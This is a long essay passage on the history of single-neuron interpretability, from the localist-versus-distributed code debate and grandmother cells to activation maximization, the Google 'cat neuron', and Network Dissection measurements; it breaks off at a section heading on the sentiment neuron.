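In 1999 Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published an influential model of object recognition that also alternated between the two kinds of cell. Its C-cells took the maximum of their inputs, so the strongest input alone determined the response. The top units each preferred a particular view of an object, like cells that experimenters had found in monkeys. Riesenhuber and Poggio specified the lower features by hand and built in each top unit's selectivity by storing the pattern for its chosen view.

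When Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they kept the small receptive fields and the copying of one detector across the image. But they set all the weights by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributes to the errors at the output and adjusts it to reduce them. AlexNet learned in the same way. Gale and colleagues compare its convolutional filters to simple cells, and its "max pooling" layers, which keep the highest activation in each small area, to complex cells.

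The designers of these networks built in several features of the visual hierarchy: local receptive fields, repeated detectors, tolerance of small shifts, and receptive fields that grow from layer to layer. They also assigned each output neuron a class. They did not build in edge detectors near the input, object-part detectors in the middle, or object cells just below the output. Backpropagation only reduces errors at the output and does not require a hidden neuron to stand for one thing. Still, edge detectors did appear in the first layer, which made it tempting to expect the other detectors too.

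### Patterns instead of single neurons

In *Distributed Representations*, a chapter in a two-volume work on parallel distributed processing (PDP), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) made the best-known early case against giving each thing its own neuron. They accepted that these localist codes were easier to understand and to build by hand, but warned that this understanding could be illusory if a whole network of interacting influences produced the network's behavior.

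One argument for distributed codes is that they can represent more things with the same number of neurons. Ten neurons, each either on or off, can represent 10 things if each neuron stands for one thing and only one is on at a time. If each pattern across the neurons stands for a different thing, they can represent 2¹⁰, or 1,024, counting the pattern in which every neuron is off. With twenty neurons, the figures are 20 and 1,048,576.

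If a network used all 1,024 patterns, an error in any one neuron would produce the pattern for something else, so practical codes use fewer. A distributed code can be sparse and still keep much of its advantage in capacity. If exactly three of the ten neurons must be on, for example, there are 120 patterns, twelve times as many as in the localist code.

In a related argument, Hinton and colleagues argued that neurons can signal position more precisely as a group when each one responds to a larger area. In a localist scheme, 10,000 neurons signaling the position of a dot in a square would each cover one tile of a 100 by 100 grid, so a dot crossing the square would pass through 100 distinguishable positions. If each neuron instead covered a randomly placed circle with a radius of one-tenth of the square's side, the dot would cross about 2,000 circles. It would enter and leave each one, so the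 set of active neurons would change about 4,000 times, making the combined signal about 40 times as precise.

This method, called coarse coding, fails when several dots are close together, because the active neurons no longer show which combination of dots is present. As a rule of thumb, the circles should be no wider than the typical distance between dots that appear at the same time.

A second advantage is generalisation. A person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose four active neurons represent a chimpanzee, three of which are also active for a gorilla, and learning the fact adds 0.25 to the connection from each chimpanzee neuron to "likes onions". The three shared neurons will then activate "likes onions" for a gorilla with a strength of 0.75. Learning that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions would weaken the connections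 from neurons that all apes share, so the conclusion would depend mainly on the neurons that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

In a localist network, which has a separate neuron for each thing it represents, changing the chimpanzee neuron's connections has no direct effect on the gorilla neuron. The designer can let activity spread between neurons for similar things, and Hinton and colleagues conceded that this made localist and distributed models hard to tell apart. In a distributed network, the overlap between patterns that allows generalisation can also cause interference between unrelated facts.

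The third argument is that distributed codes tolerate damage better. Hinton and his co-authors trained a network to associate 20 three-letter strings with randomly chosen meanings, through 20 intermediate neurons that each took part in representing many words. It reached 99.9% accuracy. They then removed one intermediate neuron at a time and found 140 errors in 10,000 tests, or 1.4%. Removing a neuron usually made several words slightly less reliable without eliminating any of them. With one intermediate neuron per word and no spares, removing a neuron would have eliminated one word in 20, an error rate of about 5%.

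After random changes to the connections had reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, the researchers retrained the network on most of the words. It also improved on the words they had left out, because the same connections stored all the words. A network with a separate neuron for each word would not improve on words left out of the retraining.

Paul Smolensky, another member of the PDP group, described the idea geometrically. A layer's activity is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a concept can correspond to a pattern that does not lie along any of those axes. Someone who inspected each neuron individually would then find none that stands for the concept, even though the layer represents it.

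### The localist reply

By the late 1990s distributed models dominated connectionist psychology. Page (2000) argued in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto* that researchers had underestimated localist models. He pointed out that a localist model can also contain distributed representations, as long as it has localist ones for the things the theory is about. A model of reading, for example, might represent letters as patterns of activity while having a neuron for each word.

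Page's definition of a localist neuron is looser than many critics assumed. *Localist models are compatible with information measures* (Page, 2017) restates the definition as requiring that every familiar item have at least one neuron that responds more to it than to anything else, and that the system be able to use that difference. The neuron may respond quite strongly to other things. A neuron with an activation of 10 for one familiar face and 9 for every other face could qualify, even though its selectivity index would be only about 0.05.

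This definition allows spare copies of a neuron, like the thousands of mother cells in Lettvin's story, so a localist code can survive damage, though it needs extra neurons to do so. The definition also makes localist codes hard to rule out with recordings. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed 14 face cells in monkeys and found that the number of faces that could be identified from the cells' responses grew exponentially with the number of cells. They took this as strong evidence for a distributed code.

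Page tested the inference on a simulated network that he knew to be localist. It had 110 neurons, one for each of 110 face pictures, and each responded more strongly the more a picture resembled its own. He measured up to 14 neurons at a time, excluding the neuron for whichever face he was showing. Each extra neuron supplied roughly 0.23 to 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 in the monkeys, and the number of identifiable faces again grew exponentially. This happened because a neuron for one person also helps to tell other people apart, since it responds more to her sister, for example, than to someone who looks nothing like her.

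The simulation is a good objection to the inference from recordings, but it does not overturn the capacity argument, because Page's network still needed one neuron for each of the 110 faces.

In *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, a reply to the manifesto, Plaut and McClelland (2000) argued that modellers should specify a task and a learning procedure and then find out which code develops, rather than decide in advance what each neuron means. They noted that localist models often generalise only because their inputs are already distributed patterns. This also applies to Page's later face network, where each picture was a list of 50 numbers before it reached a localist neuron. They also asked how such a model would determine whether an input, such as a misspelling of "Antarctica", was new enough to need its own neuron.

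Plaut and McClelland expected the overlap between learned patterns to depend on the task. Learning should favour overlapping patterns when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English aloud, and less overlap when similar inputs may need unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces. That left open whether ordinary training could produce neurons for individual things.

### Holding several words at once

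In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed back into one another and can hold information over time. A network that had to remember one word at a time learned a distributed code, but one that had to hold several words at once over the same neurons developed neurons for individual letters and words. The more words it had to combine, the more of these neurons it developed.

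These neurons met a much stricter criterion than Page's definition. Gale and colleagues explain that every input in a neuron's preferred category had to activate it more than any input outside the category. The AlexNet butterfly neuron would not meet this criterion because it did not respond to some monarchs.

The explanation is a problem called the superposition catastrophe: when a network adds together two distributed patterns, it may be impossible to recover what went into the mixture. Suppose four neurons represent four names:

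- RACHEL: 1, 1, 0, 0
- MONICA: 0, 0, 1, 1
- JOEY: 1, 0, 1, 0
- ROSS: 0, 1, 0, 1

Each pattern is clear by itself. But RACHEL plus MONICA gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and so does JOEY plus ROSS. With one neuron for each name, the two pairs would activate different neurons and there would be no ambiguity. (This is a different matter from superposition in later work on neural networks, which means storing more features than there are neurons.)

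The problem also affects the capacity argument. Ten localist neurons also have 1,024 on-off patterns, which can represent every combination of the ten things. A distributed code that uses all the patterns for single things has none left for combinations. Hinton and colleagues recognised this difficulty in 1986. They proposed separate groups of neurons for different roles, so that "chimpanzee" and "onion" need not share neurons, and suggested that people's limited ability to process several structures at once might reflect the same constraint.

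In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues next tested whether selective neurons would prevent generalisation, as supporters of distributed codes might expect. Their network had 200 hidden neurons and had to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. The words came from an artificial language of 1,000 possible three-sound words. After training on 30 words, the network could recall lists of those words but failed almost completely on new ones. After training on 300, it recalled new words very well.

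The network learned localist codes when it generalised successfully. Bowers and colleagues concluded this by recording the hidden neurons' responses and by removing the neurons one at a time. They also correctly predicted which earlier networks of this kind had localist codes, based on whether those networks could handle new items. But vocabulary size affected both the code and the performance, so the association does not by itself prove that localist neurons caused the generalisation.

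A localist code can generalise. If a network has neurons for individual letters, it can represent a new word by activating a new combination of them. The code is localist for letters and distributed for words, and new words benefit from sharing letter neurons with old ones.

### When simple classifiers learn localist codes

Image classifiers such as AlexNet usually process one picture at a time and have no recurrent memory, so they do not face the same pressure. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) looked for localist neurons in much simpler feed-forward networks with one hidden layer. The inputs were strings of 500 ones and zeros, divided into ten classes. Every string in a class had ones in the same block of 50 places, and the rest of the string was partly random.

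All the networks learned to classify the strings perfectly. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden neurons were localist, meaning that their activations for one class did not overlap with their activations for the others. Some of these were "off" neurons, which had lower activations for their class than for all the others. These results show that ordinary feed-forward networks can learn localist neurons, although most of the hidden neurons were not localist.

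Localist neurons became rarer when the researchers randomly turned ones in each class's shared block into zeros, and they disappeared when about 40% of the ones were gone. The block was still nearly twice as dense in ones as the rest of the string, so members of each class still had something in common. Gale and colleagues concluded that the neurons depended on a reliable shared feature that the network could use as a shortcut. Photographs of cats have no feature as convenient as a fixed block of 50 ones, so the percentages may not apply to them.

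The output format also mattered. Most of the networks had to produce a distributed pattern of 50 numbers for each class. When the researchers switched to one output neuron per class, as in a standard image classifier, far fewer localist neurons appeared in the hidden layer. They suggested that a network needs only a few localist neurons and that the output layer now supplied them. If so, the layer just below a classifier's output is an unlikely place to find them.

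Another experiment used dropout, a training method that silences random neurons at each step. The networks averaged 18 localist neurons without dropout, 16 with 20% dropout, 21 with 50%, 35 with 70% and 74 with 90%. Gale and her co-authors took this as a sign that localist codes protect against noise. With 20% dropout, they reasoned, a distributed code loses some of its information every time, whereas a single localist neuron is untouched 80% of the time. But 20% dropout slightly reduced the number of localist neurons, and the large increases came at levels that people seldom use.

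Gale and colleagues later found no hidden neurons in AlexNet that met the strict localist standard. This fits the superposition explanation, but they cautioned that the recurrent networks with localist neurons were also far smaller than AlexNet, so size might explain the difference.

The theoretical arguments could not have settled which kind of code AlexNet uses. Each of its last two hidden layers has more than four neurons per class, which is enough for a localist code, but the superposition catastrophe does not force it to use one. The arguments establish which codes can work and what resources each requires, but backpropagation need not find the most efficient one, so researchers have to examine a trained network's neurons to learn which code it uses.

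## Pictures of what excites a neuron most

To learn what a hidden neuron does, researchers have to experiment on it, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with cells in the cat's cortex. An artificial neuron is far easier to study than a cat's, because the experimenter knows every weight that leads to it and a computer can record its response to a million photographs. From 2009, researchers used these advantages to make pictures of what excites individual neurons. The pictures probably did more than any measurement to spread the belief in class-selective neurons.

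### Ranking photographs and generating images

The simpler method is to rank real pictures. A researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network, records the neuron's activation for each one and displays the few with the highest activations. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that someone has to decide how many pictures to keep and work out what they have in common, and that it can be unclear which part of a picture excited the neuron. If the top pictures all show dogs on lawns, the neuron may be responding to the dogs or to the grass.

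Erhan and colleagues saw no need to limit the search to existing pictures. They proposed calculating an image that excites the neuron as much as possible, and called this activation maximization:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here *x* is an image, written as a list of pixel values, *h* is the neuron's activation, and *θ* stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The formula defines *x*\* as the image that activates the neuron most among all images with norm *ρ*.

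Without a limit on the image's norm, there may be no image that excites a neuron most. Suppose an image has two pixels and the neuron's activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. Doubling both pixels doubles the activation, so the activation can grow without limit. If the norm has to be 1, the best image is x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.8, with an activation of 5. These pixel values are the neuron's weights divided by 5. For any neuron in the first layer, the image that excites it most is likewise a scaled copy of its filter.

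Deeper neurons have no such shortcut, so the computer searches step by step:

1. Start with an image of random pixels.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers make up the gradient, ∂h/∂x.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂h/∂x, where *η* sets the size of the step.
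4. Rescale the image to the required norm.
5. Repeat until the activation hardly rises any more.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) explains that this procedure is nearly the same as training, except that it changes the image instead of the weights. The method is still in use, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same update rule. The method can get stuck at an image that no small change would improve, even if a very different image would excite the neuron more.

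Erhan and colleagues tried it on two kinds of three-layer network, trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starting images for each neuron, and to their surprise most runs ended at roughly the same image. They also tested each image on the other neurons, and it mostly excited only the neuron they had made it for. In the digit networks, the images for some third-layer neurons contained shapes resembling digits. They concluded that displaying the image "provides a good characterization of what the unit does".

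This worked less well on larger patches. At 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged on a single image. Erhan and colleagues thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher neuron as images grew, but they hoped convolutional networks would do better. The method became famous three years later through neurons in a network whose input images had 100 times as many pixels as those patches.

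### The YouTube network

Le and colleagues trained that network on 10 million colour frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. To estimate how common faces were, they ran a standard face detector on 100,000 small patches of the frames, and it found faces in fewer than 3% of the patches.

The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input and so needs no labels. Its nine layers were a sequence of three, repeated three times. The first layer responded to patterns in small patches, the second pooled neighbouring responses so that small shifts mattered less, and the third evened out differences in contrast. Le and colleagues compared the alternation of the first two to Fukushima's neocognitron, but they did not copy filters across the image. Each neuron received input from only one region and had its own weights. This gave the network a billion weights,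 about a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time.

The network was trained to reconstruct its input accurately, with a penalty that encouraged it to keep only a few pooling neurons active. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Each copy of the network was split across 169 machines, and five copies trained in parallel on different portions of the data, sending their updates to shared servers.

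Le and colleagues used labels only afterwards, to search for a face neuron. They assembled 37,000 test pictures, 13,026 of faces and the rest of random objects from ImageNet. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the one that best separated the faces from the other pictures. They then picked the neuron whose threshold separated them best.

They did the same for cat faces and human bodies, two other common sights on YouTube, using test sets with the same proportion of positive examples. The simple filters in the comparison were the best of 100,000 patches taken straight from the training images:

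| Category | Always answering "no" | Best neuron before training | Best simple filter | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67–68% | 74.8% |

When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the frames in which their detector had found a face, the best neuron's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, so the original network had learned something from faces in particular. Its face neuron kept responding when they shifted, enlarged or rotated a small set of faces.

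These neurons were mediocre detectors, though. The cat test set had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. The best neuron was 74.8% accurate, so it misclassified about 7,200 pictures, while always answering "no cat" would have misclassified 10,000. Le and colleagues also chose the neuron and its threshold using the same pictures on which they reported its accuracy, which inflated the result a little.

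The pictures gave a stronger impression. Le and colleagues showed the 48 test pictures that excited the face neuron most, along with an image from activation maximization. They said the results confirmed that the neuron "indeed learns the concept of faces", and concluded that they had obtained neurons that "function as detectors for faces, human bodies, and cat faces".

The paper's main practical result did not depend on any one of these neurons. Le and colleagues attached a classifier to the network's whole top layer, then trained the classifier and network together on labelled pictures. The system classified 15.8% of pictures correctly among about 22,000 ImageNet categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. The same network reached 13.6% without any training on unlabelled images, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not require the face and cat neurons that had emerged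 from unlabelled data.

### How it became "the cat neuron"

Most of the experiments in the paper were about the face neuron, but the public heard about the cat neuron. Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng, who led the project, announced the work on Google's blog in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (2012). They wrote that, "to our amusement", one neuron had "learned to respond strongly to pictures of... cats", and did not mention the face neuron. *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), a New York Times article, quoted Dean as saying that the system "basically invented the concept of a cat".

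Other outlets followed. The BBC's *Google computer works out how to spot cats* and the Los Angeles Times' *Google’s artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats* didn't mention faces and bodies until well into the story. In August, Vanhoucke (2012), a member of Google's speech team, joked in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* about the point of building "a gigantic cat detector".

Ng described the neuron in stronger terms in a radio interview (transcribed in WUOT's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats*, 2012). He said the team had looked for a neuron that would "respond strongly only to a picture of a cat", and had found one. That comes close to the definition of a grandmother cell, but a neuron that misclassified a quarter of its test pictures does not fit that definition. Ng also said that "the point wasn't to find a cat" and that cats were just one of the things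 the team had happened to look for. Scientific American's *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats* later used this remark to correct reports that the researchers had taught a computer to recognise cats.

The coverage also strengthened the link with the brain. Markoff wrote that the network appeared to mirror biologists' theories about individual neurons that learn to detect significant objects, and then described the "grandmother neuron". Ng was more careful and called the comparison between the network's weights and the brain's synapses "loose and frankly awful". X's *Brain*, a later account by the Google laboratory where the project began, is less cautious. It says the project demonstrated that artificial networks mirrored "a key theory of how the human brain works". It also says the team fed the network pictures of cats, but the frames came from random videos.

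Some accounts placed less importance on the cat. A Google employee writing in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* took the main lesson to be that computing power had become the limiting factor in machine learning. The New York Times had helped make the cat neuron famous, but its article *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) gave a very different explanation. It compared a network to a democracy in which "the pattern of votes" mattered and the definition of "cat" had no special place.

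### Making the pictures clearer

A single best image does not show a neuron's invariances, the changes to an image that leave its response the same. An upright face, for example, does not show whether the neuron would also respond to a tilted one. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made this objection to Erhan and colleagues' method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. One remedy was to measure how fast the response falls as the image changes slightly in different directions. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* shows that displaying the directions in which the response falls slowly gives information the best image lacks. Zeiler and Fergus thought this too crude for higher layers, where a neuron may be invariant to large and complicated changes.

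They went back to real pictures instead. For each feature map, they displayed the patches that excited it most. Beside each patch they placed a second image, made by tracing the activation back through the layers to the pixels. This image emphasized the structures in the patch that had excited the feature map, so it could help distinguish a response to a dog from a response to the grass.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied activation maximization to a convolutional classifier. Its images of classes showed what excited neurons in the output layer, so they were not evidence of class-selective neurons in the hidden layers. The paper blurred this difference by also describing Le and colleagues' pictures, which came from hidden neurons in a network trained without labels, as showing "class models".

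These images were often hard to recognise. If the search only has to raise the activation, it tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore added a penalty, known as a regularizer, and maximised

h(x) − λR(x)

where *R* is large for images that look unnatural and *λ* sets how much this matters. One regularizer penalises extreme pixel values, and another, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Researchers also altered the image during the search, for instance by blurring it or shifting it slightly at random, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up.

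In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues combined several such techniques to make clearer images. They also released a program that displayed a network's activations live as a person moved objects in front of a webcam. They claimed only that watching the activations "helps build valuable intuitions about how convnets work". In the same year, Google's DeepDream applied activation maximization to all the neurons in a layer at once, and its dreamlike images spread far beyond the research community.

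In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues published *Feature Visualization*, which had some of the clearest images yet of what excites neurons in different layers. Leavitt and Morcos later described this work and its successors as proposing single-neuron selectivity as "a building block for understanding DNNs" (deep neural networks). But Olah and colleagues knew that a single image could mislead, so they made several different ones for each neuron. They also did not assume that neurons were the right things to visualise, since Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random directions in a layer seemed just as meaningful.

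A regularizer can make an image clearer without making it more accurate. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the image mixes what excites the neuron with what the regularizer favours. For instance, a penalty on rough textures will make every neuron's image smooth, even if the neuron responds to rough textures.

### What the top pictures leave out

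A neuron's top pictures show only its strongest responses. The top nine out of 1.3 million photographs might all show cats, while the neuron is also moderately active for tens of thousands of other pictures, and the next layer receives those moderate activations too. Agrawal and colleagues raised this objection in 2014, and the AlexNet butterfly neuron later confirmed it.

Images that excite a unit moderately can also differ from those that excite it most. Zhou and colleagues found an example in DINOv3, a large vision model, though it involves a learned feature rather than a neuron. They obtained such features by training a second network, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's activity in terms of a few active features from a large set. At lower activations, images for this feature contained green surfaces and white lines, as on a tennis court, and often no ball. At the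 highest activations, they consistently contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the top images would probably call the feature a ball detector and overlook its response to courts.

Generated images can also mislead by looking unlike the images that usually excite a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate this with an example from Ferenc Huszár. A neuron responds to random noise, in which each pixel is mid-grey plus a random amount, and it activates most for the most probable image of this kind. Small deviations from grey are more likely than large ones, so the most probable image is a plain grey square. Yet noise almost never looks like that, because the small deviations add up across pixels. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the typical distance from plain grey is √10,000, or 100, times the typical deviation of one pixel. Activation maximization therefore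 produces a grey square, although the images that excite this neuron in practice look like television static.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, argued that many neurons have several preferred images, not the single one that activation maximization suggests. The output neuron for grocery stores, for example, has to respond both to shop fronts and to rows of vegetables, and a search that ignores this may produce a jumble of the two. To avoid that, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the pictures that excited a neuron into groups of similar ones, averaged some pictures from each group, and started a separate search from each average. This produced a set of images for each neuron, one for each "facet".

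A neuron can have several facets and still be class-selective. Shop fronts and vegetables look very different, but both belong to the class "grocery store". One picture may therefore not be enough to describe a neuron, even one that stands for a single class.

Zhou and colleagues compared how consistent the images were for neurons and for learned features. They sampled 100 of each from DINOv3, generated four images for each with the same method, and had a language model, GPT-5.4, rate from 1 to 4 how clearly the four images shared a concept. Neurons averaged 2.24 and learned features averaged 2.90. Scores were above 2.5 for 28% of neurons and 74% of features.

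The exact gap may not generalise, because this was a small pilot with a single AI rater and the researchers had designed their image generator with learned features in mind. More than a quarter of the neurons passed, so some do have consistent preferences. But these neurons are the most likely to appear in a figure, and a reader who sees only them will get the wrong idea of the rest.

### Why people found the pictures convincing

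In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos tried to explain why researchers had relied so heavily on pictures like these. A whole layer's activity has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which nobody can visualise, so one neuron with one picture is much easier to think about. They warned that "an evocative graphic can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is accurate, and that viewers may see in it what they already believed, as in a Rorschach test. Researchers can make this worse, even unintentionally, by choosing the most striking examples.

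Their best evidence came from saliency maps, a related kind of picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced all the weights in trained networks with random ones and found that many saliency methods produced almost the same maps as before. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The maps had seemed reasonable because people also pay attention to edges. In another experiment, saliency maps did not help people predict a network's output.

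A picture from activation maximization does depend on the neuron, and anyone can check that the neuron responds strongly to it, so these results do not show that such pictures are equally uninformative. But it is doubtful whether researchers can infer the neuron's whole behaviour from that response, and then its role in the network. Leavitt and Morcos recommended that researchers show where their examples lie in the full distribution of responses, measure what they can, and be most sceptical of the pictures they find most impressive.

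Leavitt and Morcos regarded visualization as a good source of hypotheses to test by other methods, and they did not want researchers to give it up. People who use it have often defended it in similar terms. Erhan and colleagues compared it to the study of single cells in neuroscience, acknowledged its limitations, and hoped it would help researchers compare networks. The first-layer filters in one of their networks looked so unpromising that they might have dismissed the whole model, but pictures of the higher layers showed that it had learned something interesting.

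Zeiler and Fergus used pictures of AlexNet's first two layers to make the network more accurate. The pictures showed gaps and distortions in the patterns the network detected, so the two researchers gave the first layer smaller filters and applied them at more closely spaced positions. The improvement in accuracy was a test that did not depend on how persuasive the pictures were. But it concerned filters for edges and textures, and did not require assuming that any neuron stood for a class.

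## Measurements of how selective neurons are

The best-known pictures of what excites a neuron came from a few chosen neurons, so starting in 2014 researchers counted selective neurons across whole layers. The early counts were high enough to make class-selective neurons seem typical. Stricter measurements on similar networks then found hardly any neurons that could reliably identify a category. The results disagree mostly because the measures define success differently.

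### Counting object detectors in a scene network

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two networks with the AlexNet design. One had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into object categories, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network never received object labels, so any neurons it had for beds or lamps had developed because they helped it recognise scenes.

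An experiment suggested that this network relied on objects to classify scenes. The researchers took scenes that it classified correctly and removed labelled objects or regions one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal affected the classification least, until the network got the scene wrong. The last version it classified correctly contained the bed in 87% of bedroom scenes and a bookcase in 96% of bookstore scenes.

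To learn what each neuron responded to, Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each neuron, workers saw the 60 pictures that activated it most, each showing only the region responsible for the response. They then did three things:

1. They described the theme of the pictures in their own words, for example "car", "blue" or "vertical lines".
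2. They marked every picture that did not fit the theme.
3. They put the theme into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes.

The researchers added three pictures that did not belong, and workers had to mark these before they could submit their answers. A neuron's precision was the percentage of its pictures that fitted the theme. The main counts include only neurons with a precision above 75%, or at least 46 of the 60 pictures. About 60% of the neurons in each layer met this threshold.

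In the lower layers, these neurons mostly responded to colours and simple elements, and in the higher layers more of them responded to objects and scenes. The researchers judged that 141 of the 256 neurons in the scene network's last convolutional layer detected objects. Of these, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, and each lamp neuron responded most strongly to a different type of lamp. The object network had 15 neurons for dogs and several more for parts of dogs.

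In the scene network, the number of neurons selective for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a labelled set of scenes, and 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart. This is good evidence that training on scenes shapes neurons around useful objects, not just common ones.

It is weaker evidence about how reliably any of these neurons detects its object, because the workers judged only the top 0.03% of about 200,000 pictures.

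These neurons were also not selective for scenes, which were the network's classes. A neuron that detects lamps would respond to bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, so its selectivity index for scenes might be low. Zhou and colleagues described objects as a distributed code for scenes, because many scenes share the same objects.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), a follow-up study, described such neurons in stronger terms. It used networks in which each class score was a weighted sum of the average activations in the last feature maps, so one could list the neurons with the largest weights for any class. For Lakeland terriers, these included neurons for dog faces and fur, and for living rooms, neurons for sofas, tables and fireplaces. The study inferred that the network "actually learns a bag of words", each word being a "class-specific unit". But "class-specific"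 is misleading, because ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog and a neuron for dog faces is presumably useful for most of them.

### Network Dissection

Human raters are slow, and newer networks had many more neurons, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the procedure in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of photographs labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, so the researchers could treat each neuron as a tool for outlining a concept and score how well it did so.

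For a neuron *k*, they first found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. They enlarged its feature map to the size of the picture and marked the region above that level, M_k(x). They then compared this region with L_c(x), the pixels labelled as concept *c*:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums run over the pictures *x*. The numerator counts pixels that are in both regions, and the denominator counts pixels that are in at least one, so the score is called intersection over union (IoU). It is 1 if the regions match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. If a neuron passed this threshold for several concepts, they used the one with the highest score.

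This is a low threshold. If a concept and a neuron's active region each cover 0.5% of all pixels and overlap on 0.0385%, together they cover 0.9615%, and the score is 0.04. The overlap is then only about 8% of the neuron's active region and about 8% of the concept. But two unrelated regions of this size would overlap on only 0.0025% of pixels, so the overlap at the threshold is still about 15 times what chance would produce.

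The IoU threshold of 0.04 is too strict for large concepts. A region covering 0.5% of pixels cannot exceed it for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, even if the region lies entirely inside the concept. A neuron that responded only to sky might therefore not count as a detector. Bau and colleagues reported that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for deciding how many detectors one network has.

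Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, gave a breakdown by layer for the AlexNet-type network trained on scenes. These counts came from people. Raters wrote a description of each neuron's top picture patches, other raters checked it, and a neuron counted as interpretable if its description passed. Raters also judged the automatic labels for the interpretable neurons:

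| Convolutional layer | Interpretable neurons | Colours, textures and materials | Object parts | Objects | Scenes | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 100 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 110 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 100 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 43 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 71% |

In the fifth layer, about three-quarters of the neurons had a description that people accepted, and 45% had one that named an object. This table is consistent with a hierarchy running from edges to objects, but the raters again saw only each neuron's top patches.

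Larger networks gave similar results. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, after training it on scenes. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Neurons two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25). Each concept is counted once per layer, although several neurons often matched the same one.

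The 2017 measurements also gave an early hint that a network can have fewer interpretable neurons without being less accurate. Networks with more object detectors tended to provide better features for recognising human actions, but networks trained with and without human labels formed two separate clusters, so the type of training might explain the correlation. When the researchers added batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, the number of concepts that neurons matched fell considerably, but accuracy on scenes rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

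Network Dissection was fairly careful about what its method measured. It expected hidden layers to be only partly localist, and stated that the score does not measure how useful a layer is for classification. It also found that random directions in a layer matched concepts less often than single neurons did. But a phrase like "114 object detectors" is easy to repeat without mentioning the 0.04 threshold or the top image patches it was based on.

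### The sentiment neuron

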